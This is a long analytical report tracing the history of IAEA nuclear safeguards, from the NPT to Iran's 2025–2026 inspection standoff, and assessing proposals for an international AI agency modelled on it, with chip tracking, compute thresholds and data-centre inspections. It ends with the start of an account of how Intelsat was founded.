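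The glut was only partly to blame. The founders had also left members free to trade outside the agency, and the largest supplier, which had done the most to create the agency, used that freedom to bypass it. An agency that offers access in return for inspection has influence only over countries that cannot get the same access elsewhere on easier terms.

The agency turned to more modest work. In 1958 thirteen members offered 140 training fellowships, and the agency's scientists began helping poorer countries use radioactive materials in medicine and farming. Spending on this help rose from about $2.3 million in 1961 to $24.4 million in 1981. The help was useful, but some observers asked whether the world needed a new organisation for services that existing UN agencies could provide.

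### How inspectors' powers grew

| Rules | What inspectors could check | What remained outside |
|---|---|---|
| 1961 | Reactors of up to 100 megawatts of heat, and their fuel, where an agreement covered them | Larger reactors, and every plant without an agreement |
| 1964–1968 | Reactors of any size, and plants that process or manufacture fuel, where an agreement covered them | Anything the country built or bought without an agreement |
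| NPT agreements, from the early 1970s | All the nuclear material a country declared, mainly at agreed points in declared plants | In practice, material and plants the country hid |
| Additional Protocol, from 1997 | Also uranium mines, centrifuge workshops, and any building on a nuclear site at short notice | Countries that have not accepted the protocol, and most work on a bomb that uses no nuclear material |

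The IAEA's Board of Governors held 25 meetings on whether to hire the first staff for its safeguards division. According to the US State Department, India again led the opposition when the Board first formally debated safeguards. Soviet representatives described safeguards as a spider's web in which capitalists meant to catch the developing countries. The Western members still had enough votes to place Japan's three tons of uranium under safeguards in 1959 and to approve general rules for small reactors in 1961. The agency carried out its first inspection in 1962 at a research reactor in Norway.

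The Soviet Union changed its position in 1963. Fischer connects the change with the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, after which the superpowers looked for common ground in nuclear arms control. American policy changed too. A committee under the physicist Henry Smyth advised the Kennedy administration to persuade countries receiving American nuclear help to accept the agency's inspectors in place of American ones. The agency so gained work that the bilateral agreements had taken from it. Between 1964 and 1968, the Board extended the rules to large reactors and to the plants that handle their fuel.

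These rules applied plant by plant. A government could admit inspectors to an imported reactor while running an uninspected one, built without outside help, a few hundred metres away. This broke no promise, because the government had agreed to inspections only of the imported reactor. India, Israel and Pakistan, which never joined the NPT, still have agreements of this type.

### The bargain under the NPT

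France tested a nuclear weapon in 1960 and China in 1964. There were rumours that Israel would soon have the bomb, and French, German and Italian politicians had discussed whether West Germany and Italy might acquire it. Kennedy said there could be 15 to 25 nuclear-armed states by the mid-1970s. Ireland had been urging a treaty against the spread of these weapons since 1958, but the United States and the Soviet Union did not present drafts until 1965.

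The American draft would have let Euratom's members rely on their own safeguards system. The Soviet Union objected that this amounted to a few NATO countries inspecting themselves. The compromise required every state without nuclear weapons to accept IAEA safeguards, but let the Euratom countries negotiate their agreement with the agency as a group.

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature in 1968, required states without nuclear weapons that joined it to accept safeguards on all the nuclear material in their peaceful activities, whether or not they had asked the IAEA for help. This arrangement is known as full-scope safeguards. In return, the treaty recognised their right to peaceful nuclear technology, and the states with nuclear weapons agreed to negotiate towards disarmament. The treaty did not require the states with nuclear weapons, defined as the five that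 had exploded a nuclear device before 1967, to admit inspectors. Two of them, France and China, did not join until 1992.

West Germany, Italy and Japan had enough industry to bargain over the treaty's terms. They wanted assurances that it would not obstruct their nuclear trade or keep them from advanced technologies such as uranium enrichment. West Germany and Italy also linked accepting inspection to having a say over the inspectors, arguing that countries with so many plants to inspect deserved permanent seats on the IAEA's Board of Governors. Italy led a campaign to enlarge the Board's group of most advanced members, and an amendment that took effect in 1973 made room for both countries.

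Full-scope safeguards covered far more material than the earlier rules but put tighter limits on where inspectors could go. The agency's founders had written of access to "all places and data", but industrial countries worried about commercial secrets, so the NPT agreements limited routine inspections to agreed "strategic points" in declared plants. There, inspectors could measure material and compare it with the records, in effect auditing accounts that each government had drawn up. The agency could ask for a special inspection elsewhere but almost never did before the 1990s.

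### India's test and the suppliers' export controls

In May 1974 India exploded a nuclear device made with plutonium from CIRUS, a research reactor that Canada had supplied and that used American heavy water. India had promised to use the reactor for peaceful purposes and called the test a peaceful nuclear explosion. CIRUS was not under IAEA safeguards, and India had not joined the NPT, so the agency had no breach to report.

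Seven exporting countries, including the United States, the Soviet Union and France, responded outside the agency. They began meeting in London in 1975, agreed on conditions for nuclear exports, and formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group. The group decides by consensus, and countries that only import nuclear technology cannot join. Its 1978 guidelines required recipients to accept safeguards on what they imported and called for restraint in selling enrichment plants and reprocessing plants, which extract plutonium from used fuel. In 1992 the group made full-scope safeguards, which cover all of a recipient's nuclear material, a general condition of supply. It exempted India from this condition in 2008.

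In 1955–1956, poorer countries won a small but real say in the terms of access to nuclear technology. After 1974, the supplier countries took back much of the control over those terms without amending the IAEA's Statute. They could do this because they owned the technology, and developing countries that thought the new terms unfair had no vote on them.

### Iraq and the Additional Protocol

Iraq had joined the NPT and accepted full-scope safeguards. Inspectors regularly checked its declared material at Tuwaitha, a research centre near Baghdad, and found nothing missing. But Iraqi scientists were secretly working on ways to enrich uranium for a bomb, both in other buildings at Tuwaitha and elsewhere in the country. Iraq had not declared this work, so it did not appear in the accounts that inspectors checked.

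Iraq's secret nuclear programme came to light in 1991, after the country lost the Gulf War. The UN Security Council required Iraq to reveal its nuclear activities and gave IAEA inspectors the right to go anywhere. No state had accepted such terms by treaty, and Iraq accepted them only because it had been defeated. The discovery showed governments how much routine inspection could miss, but it is weak evidence of how much access an undefeated government would allow.

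North Korea's first declaration under the NPT did not match the samples that IAEA inspectors took in 1992. Relying partly on American satellite pictures, the agency asked to see two more sites, and in 1993 its Board demanded a special inspection. North Korea refused and announced that it would leave the treaty. It suspended that decision, but left in 2003 and tested a weapon in 2006. Better analysis had enabled the agency to detect the false declaration without entering the relevant buildings, but the agency could not make North Korea open them.

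In May 1997 the Board of Governors approved a model Additional Protocol to the existing safeguards agreements. A state that accepts it must tell the agency about its uranium mines, its manufacture of enrichment equipment and its research on the nuclear fuel cycle, even where no nuclear material is present. Inspectors can visit any building on a nuclear site, usually at 24 hours' notice, and take swabs to test for traces of enriched uranium or plutonium. More than 140 states have brought the protocol into force, but the NPT does not require states to accept it.

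Fischer observed that governments with advanced nuclear industries tended to keep the agency at a distance while all was well and gave it more to do after a failure, including the reactor accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl. The agency's founding statute made it easier to expand inspections, because the Board could base each new system on the original permission to inspect at a state's request, without amending the inspection articles. But although the statute made stronger inspection possible, governments accepted it only in response to Iraq's secret programme.

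### Did assistance spread the means of making weapons?

Critics of Atoms for Peace had warned since Molotov's reply in 1954 that civilian reactors would help countries build bombs. The political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann tested this claim in *Spreading Temptation* (2009). He collected more than 2,000 civilian nuclear cooperation agreements that pairs of countries signed between 1950 and 2000, and compared states that had received civilian nuclear help with states that had not. Recipients were more likely to start a weapons programme and more likely to obtain a bomb, especially if they faced threats to their security. Fuhrmann found that even help that did not involve sensitive technology, such as training scientists or supplying a research reactor, raised the risk.

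His explanation was that civilian help lowers the cost of a weapons programme and gives scientists confidence that they could complete one. In a crisis, a government that would otherwise have dismissed the idea of building weapons may then be tempted to try. His two case studies were India, which fits this account well, and South Africa.

Fuhrmann studied agreements between governments, so his results did not show whether the IAEA's own programme had the same effect. In *Talking Peace, Making Weapons* (2014), Robert Brown and Jeffrey Kaplow used data on the agency's technical cooperation since 1972 and found that states receiving more of it were more likely to seek nuclear weapons. The link was strongest for help related to the nuclear fuel cycle, which includes mining uranium, making fuel and handling it after use. Much of the agency's other assistance concerns medicine, farming and water,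 where a connection with weapons is harder to imagine.

Several critics replied to Fuhrmann in the journal *International Security* in 2010. One of them, Matthew Kroenig, had argued in *Importing the Bomb* (2009) that the decisive factor in proliferation was sensitive help, meaning weapons designs, weapons-grade material, or enrichment or reprocessing plants. If he is right, suppliers can share most civilian technology fairly safely if they withhold a few items, as the Nuclear Suppliers Group has tried to do.

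Nicholas Miller went further in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2017), finding that countries with nuclear power programmes had not been significantly more likely to seek or acquire weapons. He accepts that such programmes add to a country's technical ability, but argues that they also attract attention from foreign intelligence services and make the country depend on imported fuel and equipment, so it has more to lose from sanctions. Miller studied energy programmes and Fuhrmann studied agreements, many of them with countries that never built a nuclear power station, so their results conflict less than the papers' titles suggest.

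Both studies of assistance are hard to interpret because countries choose whether to ask for it. A government already thinking about a bomb has good reason to seek civilian help, so assistance and weapons programmes would be correlated even if the help changed nobody's mind. Statistical controls can reduce this problem but probably cannot remove it, since governments hide their intentions. Few countries have ever started a weapons programme, so a handful of cases can also change the estimates. The evidence is good enough to reject the founders' hope that a promise could keep peaceful and military technology apart. It is weaker on whether the agency's help made the world more dangerous overall, because the agency also supplied inspectors, and nobody knows what the recipients would have done without the help or the inspections.

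### A fuel bank in Kazakhstan

The agency opened a nuclear fuel bank in 2019, more than sixty years after the Statute provided for one. The bank is at a metallurgical plant in Ust-Kamenogorsk in eastern Kazakhstan and holds about 90 tonnes of low-enriched uranium, enough to fill the core of one large power reactor. The uranium would need much further enrichment to be used in a bomb.

The modern bank serves as insurance, unlike the one Eisenhower proposed. A country with full-scope safeguards in good order may buy from it at the market price if a political dispute interrupts its normal supply. This is meant to give countries one less reason to build enrichment plants, which can also enrich uranium for weapons. Voluntary contributions of about $150 million paid for the project, including $50 million from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American charity backed by the investor Warren Buffett.

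No country drew on the bank in its first five years. Like insurance, the bank may have succeeded without being used, or the commercial market may have been meeting the need anyway. The countries of greatest concern were never likely to use it, because a government that wants the option of building a weapon wants its own enrichment plant. Iran had built one long before the bank opened.

### Iran since June 2025

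In 2002 an opposition group, the National Council of Resistance of Iran, exposed Iran's secret nuclear work. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) recounts that inspectors then investigated and found violations, the IAEA's Board of Governors reported Iran to the Security Council, and the Council imposed sanctions. In 2015 Iran agreed with six powers to limit its programme and give inspectors wider access in exchange for an end to sanctions. The United States withdrew from the agreement in 2018. Iran kept to the limits for a while, then began to exceed them. In February 2021 it stopped applying the Additional Protocol, so inspectors could no longer track how many centrifuges it was making.

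Inspectors could still measure Iran's declared uranium. Shortly before the war of June 2025, the IAEA calculated that Iran had about 440 kilograms enriched to 60 per cent. A bomb needs about 90 per cent, and the 2015 agreement had set a limit of 3.67 per cent, according to Arab News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. The inspectors had established that Iran held a large stock with little civilian justification, but not that it had decided to build a weapon.

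On 12 June 2025 the Board found Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement. Israel attacked the next day, and the United States bombed the nuclear sites at Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan on 22 June. Iran has not let inspectors into the bombed sites since. Iran also declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan in June, which inspectors have never seen. Outlook India's *The Nuclear Blind Spot Growing Inside Iran* reports that the agency does not know exactly where the plant is or whether it contains nuclear material. In September 2025 Britain, France and Germany used a provision of the 2015 agreement to bring back the UN sanctions.

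A second war began on 28 February 2026, and nuclear facilities were attacked again. In mid-September the agency's Director General, Rafael Grossi, said that inspectors had had virtually no access to any Iranian facility for six months, according to Israel National News' *IAEA* (2026). The timing suggests that some visits to undamaged sites had continued until the war began. In June the two sides had signed a 14-point memorandum on ending the war, and Grossi had expected inspections to go ahead, as Reuters' *UN Watchdog to Resume Iran Nuclear Inspections* (2026) reported. Iran instead declared routine inspections "materially impracticable" under continuing attack, according to *Routine nuclear inspections ‘impossible’ amid aggression* (2026) by PressTV, its state broadcaster.

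In September 2026 the Board referred Iran to the Security Council for the first time in twenty years. China and Russia, which can both veto action there, objected to the referral, according to *Iran's Nuclear Standoff*, a Savage Minds newsletter that sets out Tehran's case at length. Inspectors visited only the Bushehr power station that month. In November the agency reported that it could not conclude that Iran had kept its declared material in peaceful use, meaning that it did not know whether Iran had diverted any. The commonly cited figure of 440 kilograms is an estimate for June 2025, and nobody outside Iran has verified what remains or where it is.

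Iran objects to inspection partly because the agency has not condemned the attacks and partly because, it claims, Grossi has passed sensitive information about its sites to the United States and Israel. Savage Minds gives no evidence for this claim. But even if it is false, inspectors' records of where nuclear material is kept would be useful to an attacker. A government that expects to be bombed therefore has a reason to refuse inspection, and it can cite that reason whether or not it is hiding something.

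In this case, governments enforced the rules. *Do We Want an “IAEA for AI”?* (Wasil, 2024) emphasises that the agency can investigate and report but cannot punish. The founders' remedy, calling for the return of materials, was of no use against Iran's stockpile because Iran had enriched the uranium itself. The Security Council and individual governments applied sanctions. In 2025, Israel, which has never joined the NPT, and the United States bombed the plants without acting on the agency's behalf. The strikes damaged the plants and ended the inspections that had shown what was inside them. *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an “IAEA for AI”* (Brundage) draws a warning for AI from these strikes.

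On 19 November 2026 the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" and pressed it to readmit inspectors (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, 2026). Ten days later Mohammad Eslami, the head of Iran's nuclear organisation, replied that the IAEA could not demand inspections while it refused to condemn the strikes (The Times of Israel, *Iran says UN watchdog cannot demand inspections without condemning strikes*, 2026).

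## Proposals for an "IAEA for AI" and how well the precedent fits

In mid-2023 both OpenAI and the head of the UN called for an AI agency modelled on the IAEA, but they had different agencies in mind. In OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence*, Altman and two colleagues wrote that AI surpassing human intelligence would probably need "something like an IAEA", which would oversee every project above a set level of capability or computing power. It could inspect systems, require audits, test compliance with safety standards and restrict how developers released their models. It would concentrate on threats to humanity's survival and leave individual countries to decide questions such as what an AI may say, as Quartz reported. Altman and his colleagues also suggested an agreement, backed by such an organisation, to limit how much the most advanced AI could improve each year, although the IAEA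 has never had a comparable power over nuclear technology.

António Guterres said on 12 June 2023 that he would favour an agency inspired by the IAEA, according to China Daily's *UN chief supports creation of AI watchdog body* (2023). His immediate plan was only for an advisory body to review how AI governance could better serve human rights, the rule of law and the common good. He also pointed out that only member states, not the UN Secretariat, could create an agency, according to Organiser's *UN chief backs proposal of global AI watchdog like nuclear agency* (2023).

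Critics attacked the idea at once, before anyone had made a substantive proposal, as the Cambridge researcher Haydn Belfield later complained. Several researchers have since made detailed proposals.

### Three worked-out designs

Ho and colleagues divided the work among four institutions. A Commission on Frontier AI would assess the evidence on risks and benefits, much as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change does for the climate. An AI Safety Project would bring researchers together and give them computing power and access to advanced models. An Advanced AI Governance Organization would set standards, help countries apply them and perhaps monitor compliance. A Frontier AI Collaborative, run jointly by governments and companies, would buy or develop advanced AI and supply it to countries that lacked it. This design separates inspection from assistance, which the IAEA combines.

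Ho and colleagues did not settle which countries should belong to the Governance Organization. A broad membership would help build lasting agreement. A small group of states with leading developers could act faster on an urgent risk, but might struggle to recruit others later. Monitoring could range from countries' own reports to inspections of large data centres. In return for joining, a country might get access to the Collaborative's models or to computing power. Members might also refuse AI imports from countries that the organisation had not certified.

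*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an International AI Organization designed entirely around certifying countries. National regulators would oversee companies and individual AI projects. The organization would check whether a country's AI regulations met international standards and whether the country enforced them. A few major states could found it, according to *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI* (Trager, Kreps and Harack). Members would have to ban imports of goods containing AI from uncertified countries, and might also have to stop selling chips to those countries. Countries would therefore join to protect their trade.

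Enforcement is the likely weak point, since banning imports also hurts the country that imposes the ban. *International governance of civilian AI via jurisdictional certification* (Harack 2024) offers two versions. In the basic version, each member decides whether to restrict trade with uncertified countries, while in the strong version, a country must write the restrictions into its own law before it can be certified. Governments usually have to act together to punish a rule-breaker, and each is tempted to leave the job to the others. Under the strong version, the penalties would apply automatically unless governments acted together to avoid them. Harack adds that the scheme does not need a treaty.

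The certification scheme leaves out AI that states build for military or intelligence purposes. This makes agreement easier. But a general-purpose model can serve both civilian and military users, so a government could put a project out of the organisation's reach by moving it to the defence ministry.

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, stayed closest to the nuclear model. His International AI Agency would set standards, monitor compliance and promote access to AI, combining oversight with promotion, an approach he took from Article II of the IAEA Statute. It would grow in stages, starting with national AI safety institutes testing models and agreeing on common methods. The agency would then check whether companies kept their published commitments, and later monitor chips remotely and audit data centres.

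A second treaty, the Secure Chips Agreement, would be the counterpart of the NPT. Its members would not export large quantities of the most advanced AI chips to any country that the agency had not found compliant. The reward for joining would therefore be the right to keep buying these chips. Belfield argues that this is a strong incentive because chips are hard to stockpile. Each generation soon goes out of date, so a country that lost access would fall behind within a few years.

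Belfield thought the agency would probably consist of American allies without China, because of general hostility between the United States and China, Chinese anger at existing chip controls and Western fear of espionage. The chip agreement could work with few participants, because the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea control the supply chain. He accepted that it would encourage smuggling and that large importers such as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates might resent it. He also thought it might look hostile to China, but argued that it would at least offer a way out of controls that otherwise had no end.

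Without China, the agency would resemble the eight-state body that the United States planned in 1954 more than the IAEA that opened in 1957. The Soviet Union joined the nuclear talks once it was clear that the IAEA might go ahead without it, so starting with allies need not exclude a rival permanently. Belfield also relied on national rules that have since changed. When he wrote in September 2024, an American executive order required developers to report their largest training runs, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

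### What inspectors would look at

An IAEA for AI, as Brundage describes it, would first need to know where the largest data centres are. Its inspectors would check that no chips had gone missing and that nobody had smuggled out model weights on a portable drive. They would also audit AI models against safety and security standards.

Nuclear inspectors already do something like the first two jobs when they compare a country's uranium with its records. IAEA safeguards have no equivalent to the audit of models, because they check whether material is missing, not whether a reactor is safe. The IAEA also publishes safety standards, but governments largely decide whether to follow them. Belfield uses the word "safeguards" for both kinds of check, which makes the precedent look closer than it is. An AI agency would have to judge whether a model was dangerous, and scientists do not yet agree on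 how to do that.

Tracking chips is the more familiar task. Belfield proposes to give every advanced AI chip a unique identity and record each sale in a registry. Reports from six companies (Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta) would be enough to start the registry. The agency could check a chip's location by sending it a coded challenge and timing the reply, since a signal takes longer to return from farther away. Similar challenges could show that chips were being used for an unreported training run without revealing what they were computing. Inspectors visiting a data centre could then check only randomly chosen racks for signs of tampering.

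| | Can inspectors count it? | Can they find it if someone hides it? | Can someone copy it? | Who holds it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear material | Yes, by weight and enrichment | Sometimes, because it leaves traces | No | Mostly states in the 1950s |
| Advanced chips | Yes, if each has a registered identity | With difficulty, because they give off no radiation | Only with a highly advanced factory | Mostly companies |
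| Data centres | Yes, at least the largest | Yes for the largest, from their size and power use | Only by building another | Mostly companies |
| Training runs | Yes, by the amount of computing used | Perhaps, by monitoring the chips | Yes, and more cheaply each year | Mostly companies |
| Model weights | Only until a copy gets out | Hardly, because they fit on a portable drive | Yes, at almost no cost | Companies, or anyone once released |

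Chips are easier to control at the point of production than nuclear equipment is. According to Belfield, each sensitive item on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's list has between six and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in making AI chips have only one to three. Brundage makes a similar case by comparing the one TSMC and one ASML with the nine nuclear-armed states, though he is comparing the suppliers of one technology with the owners of another. A concentrated supply chain makes it easier to withhold new chips, but it helps inspectors less in finding chips that someone has already bought and moved.

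The largest training runs would also be hard to hide. Belfield expected that by 2030 a single run might need tens of millions of chips and five gigawatts of power, as much as a city of a million people. Brundage thinks it would be feasible to track the ten largest data centres and the ten most capable models, but much harder to track the top hundred, let alone the top thousand.

Dangerous capabilities would probably not stay with the largest developers. Ho and colleagues cite estimates that the computing power needed to train a model to a given level falls about tenfold every two years. At that rate, a model that takes 100,000 chips today would take about 10,000 in two years and 1,000 in four. The amount of plutonium needed for a bomb does not fall like this. Rules that apply above a threshold of computing power would therefore cover a new capability when it first appeared but not a few years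 later. Belfield would raise the threshold over time so that the rules affected only the largest developers, which would leave even more models outside the rules. Inspecting compute can allow time to prepare for a dangerous capability, but it probably cannot stop the capability from eventually spreading.

### Twenty-four inspection tools

Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, listed 24 tools that the IAEA uses to judge a country's nuclear programme, leaving aside whether the world needs an AI agency. The tools draw on what the country reports, what inspectors collect, and outside sources such as news reports and information from other governments. For each tool, she looked for an equivalent that could check the development of AI models or the use of compute. She then considered how technically difficult the equivalent would be, whether it needed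 several countries to cooperate, who would be willing to use it, and how soon it could start.

Krawec gave very different ratings to three tools that she discusses in detail. She rated the IAEA's database of public information as highly feasible for AI. The agency's software gathers news, scientific papers, company announcements and social media posts twice a day and labels them by country and facility, and analysts then correct the labels. A similar database for AI could cover model releases, patents and hardware shipments. Independent researchers could build it without permission from any government or company.

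Voluntary reporting received a medium rating. Some countries tell the IAEA more than they have to, for example about exports of uranium concentrate, or report more often than their agreements require. AI developers already publish "system cards" describing what a new model can do and how they tested it. They could add reports of misuse or the detailed results of attempts to break the model's safeguards. Developers would have to be willing to share this information, although Krawec suggests that the threat of legislation might persuade them.

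The itemised inventory of nuclear material received a low rating. A nuclear plant must list the type, quantity, form and location of all the nuclear material it holds, and inspectors compare the list with their own measurements. Krawec's version for AI is a confidential list of the chips and other hardware in a data centre. The obstacle is that no international body has the authority to demand such a list.

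These are one researcher's judgements, but if they are right, the inventory, which is the basis of nuclear safeguards, is the hardest of the three to transfer, while the easiest is useful even without an agency. Krawec stresses that the IAEA's system works because analysts check each source against the others. A public database would be less useful on its own because analysts would have no official declarations to compare with it. Even a complete hardware inventory would show only what equipment a company had, so inspectors would need other methods to learn how the company was using it.

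### Objections about the founding

Advocates and critics of an "IAEA for AI" tend to compare the proposed agency with the modern IAEA, whose inspectorate took forty years to build. They disagree partly about whether governments today could found such a body and partly about whether the IAEA now works well enough to copy.

A common argument against an "IAEA for AI" is that governments agreed to the IAEA because they had seen the danger of nuclear weapons at Hiroshima, and AI has produced no such shock. Wasil notes that experts still disagree about whether, when and how AI might threaten global security. Without a shared view of the threat, governments would struggle to agree on what inspectors should look for, and would have little reason to let them in.

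Belfield replies that the leading governments already treat frontier AI as a possible security problem, and that testing models will produce the missing evidence. Wasil and colleagues point out that more than 20 countries, including the United States and China, acknowledged such risks in a declaration at a 2023 summit in Britain. But the declaration committed them to very little.

Röhrlich questions the history behind the objection. She thinks it is too simple to say that Hiroshima and Nagasaki convinced world leaders to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. Eisenhower also meant his proposal to make nuclear technology acceptable despite its risks, turn public attention from bombs to peaceful uses, and shape the postwar order. The timing supports her, since the Baruch Plan failed while memory of Hiroshima was fresh and the IAEA succeeded a decade later.

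The IAEA's founding in 1957 therefore shows that rivals can create a technical agency without agreeing about the danger, provided that membership requires little of them, but not that they will accept limits on the technology they most want. The NPT came closer to showing that, but it exempted the states that already had the bomb. Boudreaux, whose work Hatz reviews, argues that even this treaty became possible only when the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both wanted to stop other states from getting the bomb. He thinks a similar agreement on AI is unlikely until the major powers agree on what a stable balance in AI would look like.

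Röhrlich also writes that most nuclear crises arose because governments disagreed about where the line between peaceful and dangerous uses was. This answers the claim that nuclear technology has a clear line and AI has none. AI negotiators would have to bargain over where to draw the line, much as the IAEA's founders did over plutonium, though AI has many more ordinary uses.

Private companies pose a harder problem for the comparison. Ian Stewart, one of the critics in Hatz's review, objected in 2023 that non-state actors do much of the research and development in AI. AI companies also have good commercial reasons to keep inspectors out. In the 1990s, the American pharmaceutical industry lobbied against inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention to protect its trade secrets, and the convention still has no inspectorate.

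Trager and colleagues would make each government answer for its own companies, so that international officials never need to enter a private laboratory. Belfield would allow only companies that accept national oversight to assemble the chips for a frontier training run. He expects regulators to have to watch only five to ten companies, which makes the task manageable but also means that those companies have a great deal to lose and can afford to lobby. Relying on national regulation works only if the United States, where most of them are based, is willing to regulate them first.

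Another objection is that the IAEA both promotes a technology and controls it. An AI agency that attracted members by spreading advanced AI might spread the capabilities it was supposed to contain. Studies linking nuclear assistance to weapons programmes support this concern, though they are disputed. Ho and colleagues see the same difficulty in their Collaborative. The most powerful models are likely to be general-purpose and easy to copy, and the models best able to defend against dangerous AI may also be the easiest to misuse.

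Ho and colleagues propose splitting the jobs between two institutions, so that the same officials would not have to do both. The conflict would remain, though, because they also suggest using the Collaborative's technology to reward countries that accept the rules. Giving members access only through the developer's servers would reduce the risk, but Ho and colleagues warn that users may learn to imitate a widely available model. This objection counts more against sharing the most capable systems than against sharing in general, because an agency could offer training, older models or special-purpose tools at much less risk.

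### Objections to the agency as it works today

Critics point out that inspectors can weigh uranium, but a trained AI model is software that anyone can copy and send abroad in an afternoon. Belfield accepts this about the finished model but not about training, which needs expensive machines and enormous amounts of electricity. Mauricio Baker, another researcher in Hatz's review, reached a similar conclusion from studying nuclear arms control. He thought checking an AI agreement could become about as manageable as checking some nuclear ones if negotiators concentrated on chips and developed verification methods early. His argument is convincing for large training runs by developers who keep their weights secure. It is much weaker once weights are public, because controls on chips can then only limit how many copies people run.

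Even people who like the IAEA model worry that the agency cannot enforce its findings. Wasil shows that the problem extends beyond nuclear technology. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which has a similar structure, suspended some of Syria's privileges in 2021 for violating the chemical weapons treaty. Stronger measures failed in the Security Council, where Syria had Russia's support. Brundage draws a similar lesson from Iran, which was bombed even though hardly anyone doubted the IAEA's main findings there.

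Both writers still see value in inspection. Wasil argues that reliable information helps governments negotiate, and that an AI agreement need not be permanent if it gives researchers time to make advanced systems safer. Brundage thinks that checking compliance with some minimum standards could reassure competitors that nobody was abandoning caution. But he warns that governments might agree only to ban the worst conduct, which would leave the agency unable to address the disputes most likely to cause a crisis.

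Belfield's chip agreement would give an AI agency a penalty that does not depend on the Security Council. It would work best against countries that must import chips, and much less well against the United States, which designs most of the chips and protects several of the allies that make them, or China, which is trying to produce its own. The two countries most likely to build the most dangerous systems would be the hardest to punish. A trade ban under the certification scheme would have the same problem, since few governments could realistically refuse every product that contained American AI. The NPT has had a similar inequality for more than fifty years, but its members at least knew which states they were exempting and what those states already had.

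Time may be a greater difficulty than enforcement. The 2015 agreement with Iran was designed so that Iran would need about a year to produce a bomb if it broke the rules, which left time to respond. Brundage thinks some dangerous changes to an AI system might take hours, minutes or seconds. A company might, for example, switch off a safety feature that was slowing down its automated research. Inspectors who visited every few months would miss this. Brundage hopes AI systems might do some of the auditing themselves, but says nobody yet knows how well this would work. To catch such fast changes, a nuclear-style inspectorate would have to rely on continuous monitoring, which governments and companies would find much harder to accept than visits.

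The IAEA runs a centre that passes on information in a nuclear emergency and lets countries ask for help. This part of the agency's work is less contested than others, and an equivalent for AI emergencies, which Wasil suggests, could be useful sooner. It would need working telephone lines and agreed contacts, but no one would have to open a data centre to foreigners.

### Which founding choices would carry over

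The IAEA now reserves 13 of the 35 seats on its Board of Governors for leading states, as Wasil and colleagues describe, and this arrangement would suit AI well. An AI agency could reserve seats for the leading countries without naming them, perhaps selecting them by computing capacity.

Taiwan's status would complicate membership in an IAEA for AI. The IAEA's founders treated uranium production as a reason to give a country a seat on its board, and the closest equivalent for AI is the production of advanced chips. If the new agency tied membership to the UN system, as the IAEA did at first, it would exclude Taiwan, which makes most of those chips. China would probably stay out of an agency that admitted Taiwan. The IAEA survived its own dispute over who represented China, but it did not need Taiwan's technology.

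The IAEA's practice of offering countries a benefit for joining is also worth copying, provided that they cannot get the benefit more easily elsewhere, as they could with the nuclear material in the IAEA's bank. Access to AI models could fail as an incentive for the same reason, since several Chinese developers already release capable models for free. Advanced chips are a better incentive because they are scarce. But the agency would lose its influence if the United States sold chips to friendly countries outside the agreement, as it once supplied research reactors. The countries that supply chips would first have to agree to restrict their own sales, which nuclear suppliers did only after India's nuclear test.

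The IAEA's founders left room for inspection to grow, which may be their most useful decision because it let hesitant governments join an agency with limited powers. Belfield relies on this history when he proposes that an AI agency begin with shared testing methods and leave data centre audits until last. This process can be slow. By his dates, the IAEA agreed its model for full inspections under the NPT some thirteen years after it was founded, and governments gave inspectors their widest powers only after the discovery in Iraq. Ho and colleagues observed in 2023 that the previous year's frontier models were already outdated and widely available. At the IAEA's pace, an AI agency would receive its powers long after the models it was founded to inspect had spread. Its founders would need to leave room to expand inspections, as the IAEA's did, and also set dates for the expansion, which the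 1956 Statute did not do.

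## How Intelsat was founded and how its votes were divided, 1961–1964

The agreements that created Intelsat in August 1964 were provisional, and the governments that signed them undertook to negotiate permanent ones. The IAEA's founders, by contrast, had agreed only to put a general review of their Statute on a later agenda. Under Intelsat's provisional agreements, the United States held 61 per cent of the votes, a share that the eighteen other founders accepted.

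Much of the evidence about the talks comes from the American side. The State Department's collection of diplomatic documents, *Energy, Diplomacy, and Global Issues*, covers the last few months of the talks. The COMSAT History Project's *Interview with William Gilbert Carter* (1985) goes back further. For about a year from July 1962, Carter was the only person in the State Department who worked full-time on satellite communications. By the time of the interview, more than twenty years later, he had gone to work for Intelsat, and he was unsure of several dates.

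### Why the United States wanted partners

On 12 April 1961 the Soviet cosmonaut Yuri Gagarin became the first person in space. Two days later President Kennedy asked his aides how the United States could win the space race. Vice President Lyndon Johnson recommended a moon landing and a global system of communications satellites, and Kennedy announced both plans to Congress on 25 May. A moon landing would take years, but satellites offered an early success. The United States had launched the first communications satellite in 1958, and the Soviet Union did not launch one until 1965.

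The US government also wanted influence in developing countries. According to Forethought, officials hoped that satellites would help to keep these countries from becoming communist, spread American culture, and loosen their economic ties to former colonial powers. Carter recalled that telephone calls between Europe's former colonies and the north went through London or Paris, which gave those cities revenue, commercial intelligence and political advantage. A global system would let the former colonies bypass them. The United States would have struggled to present such a system as a gift to the world if it had imposed it alone.

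The United States also had a commercial reason to find partners. It could build and launch the satellites by itself, but international calls also needed ground stations abroad, which foreign governments had to build or allow someone else to build. Carter thought that without European traffic the system would never have covered its costs. Some people in Washington still wanted to build it first and let other countries use it afterwards, on the assumption that nobody would boycott a service that worked. They may have been right, but European governments knew that the United States was less able to act alone in business than in engineering.

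### The system AT&T would have built

AT&T handled almost all international telephone calls that began in the United States, and it would probably have built an international satellite system if the government had done nothing. In January 1961, American regulators gave it permission to launch an experimental satellite system, and in July 1962 its Telstar satellite relayed live television.

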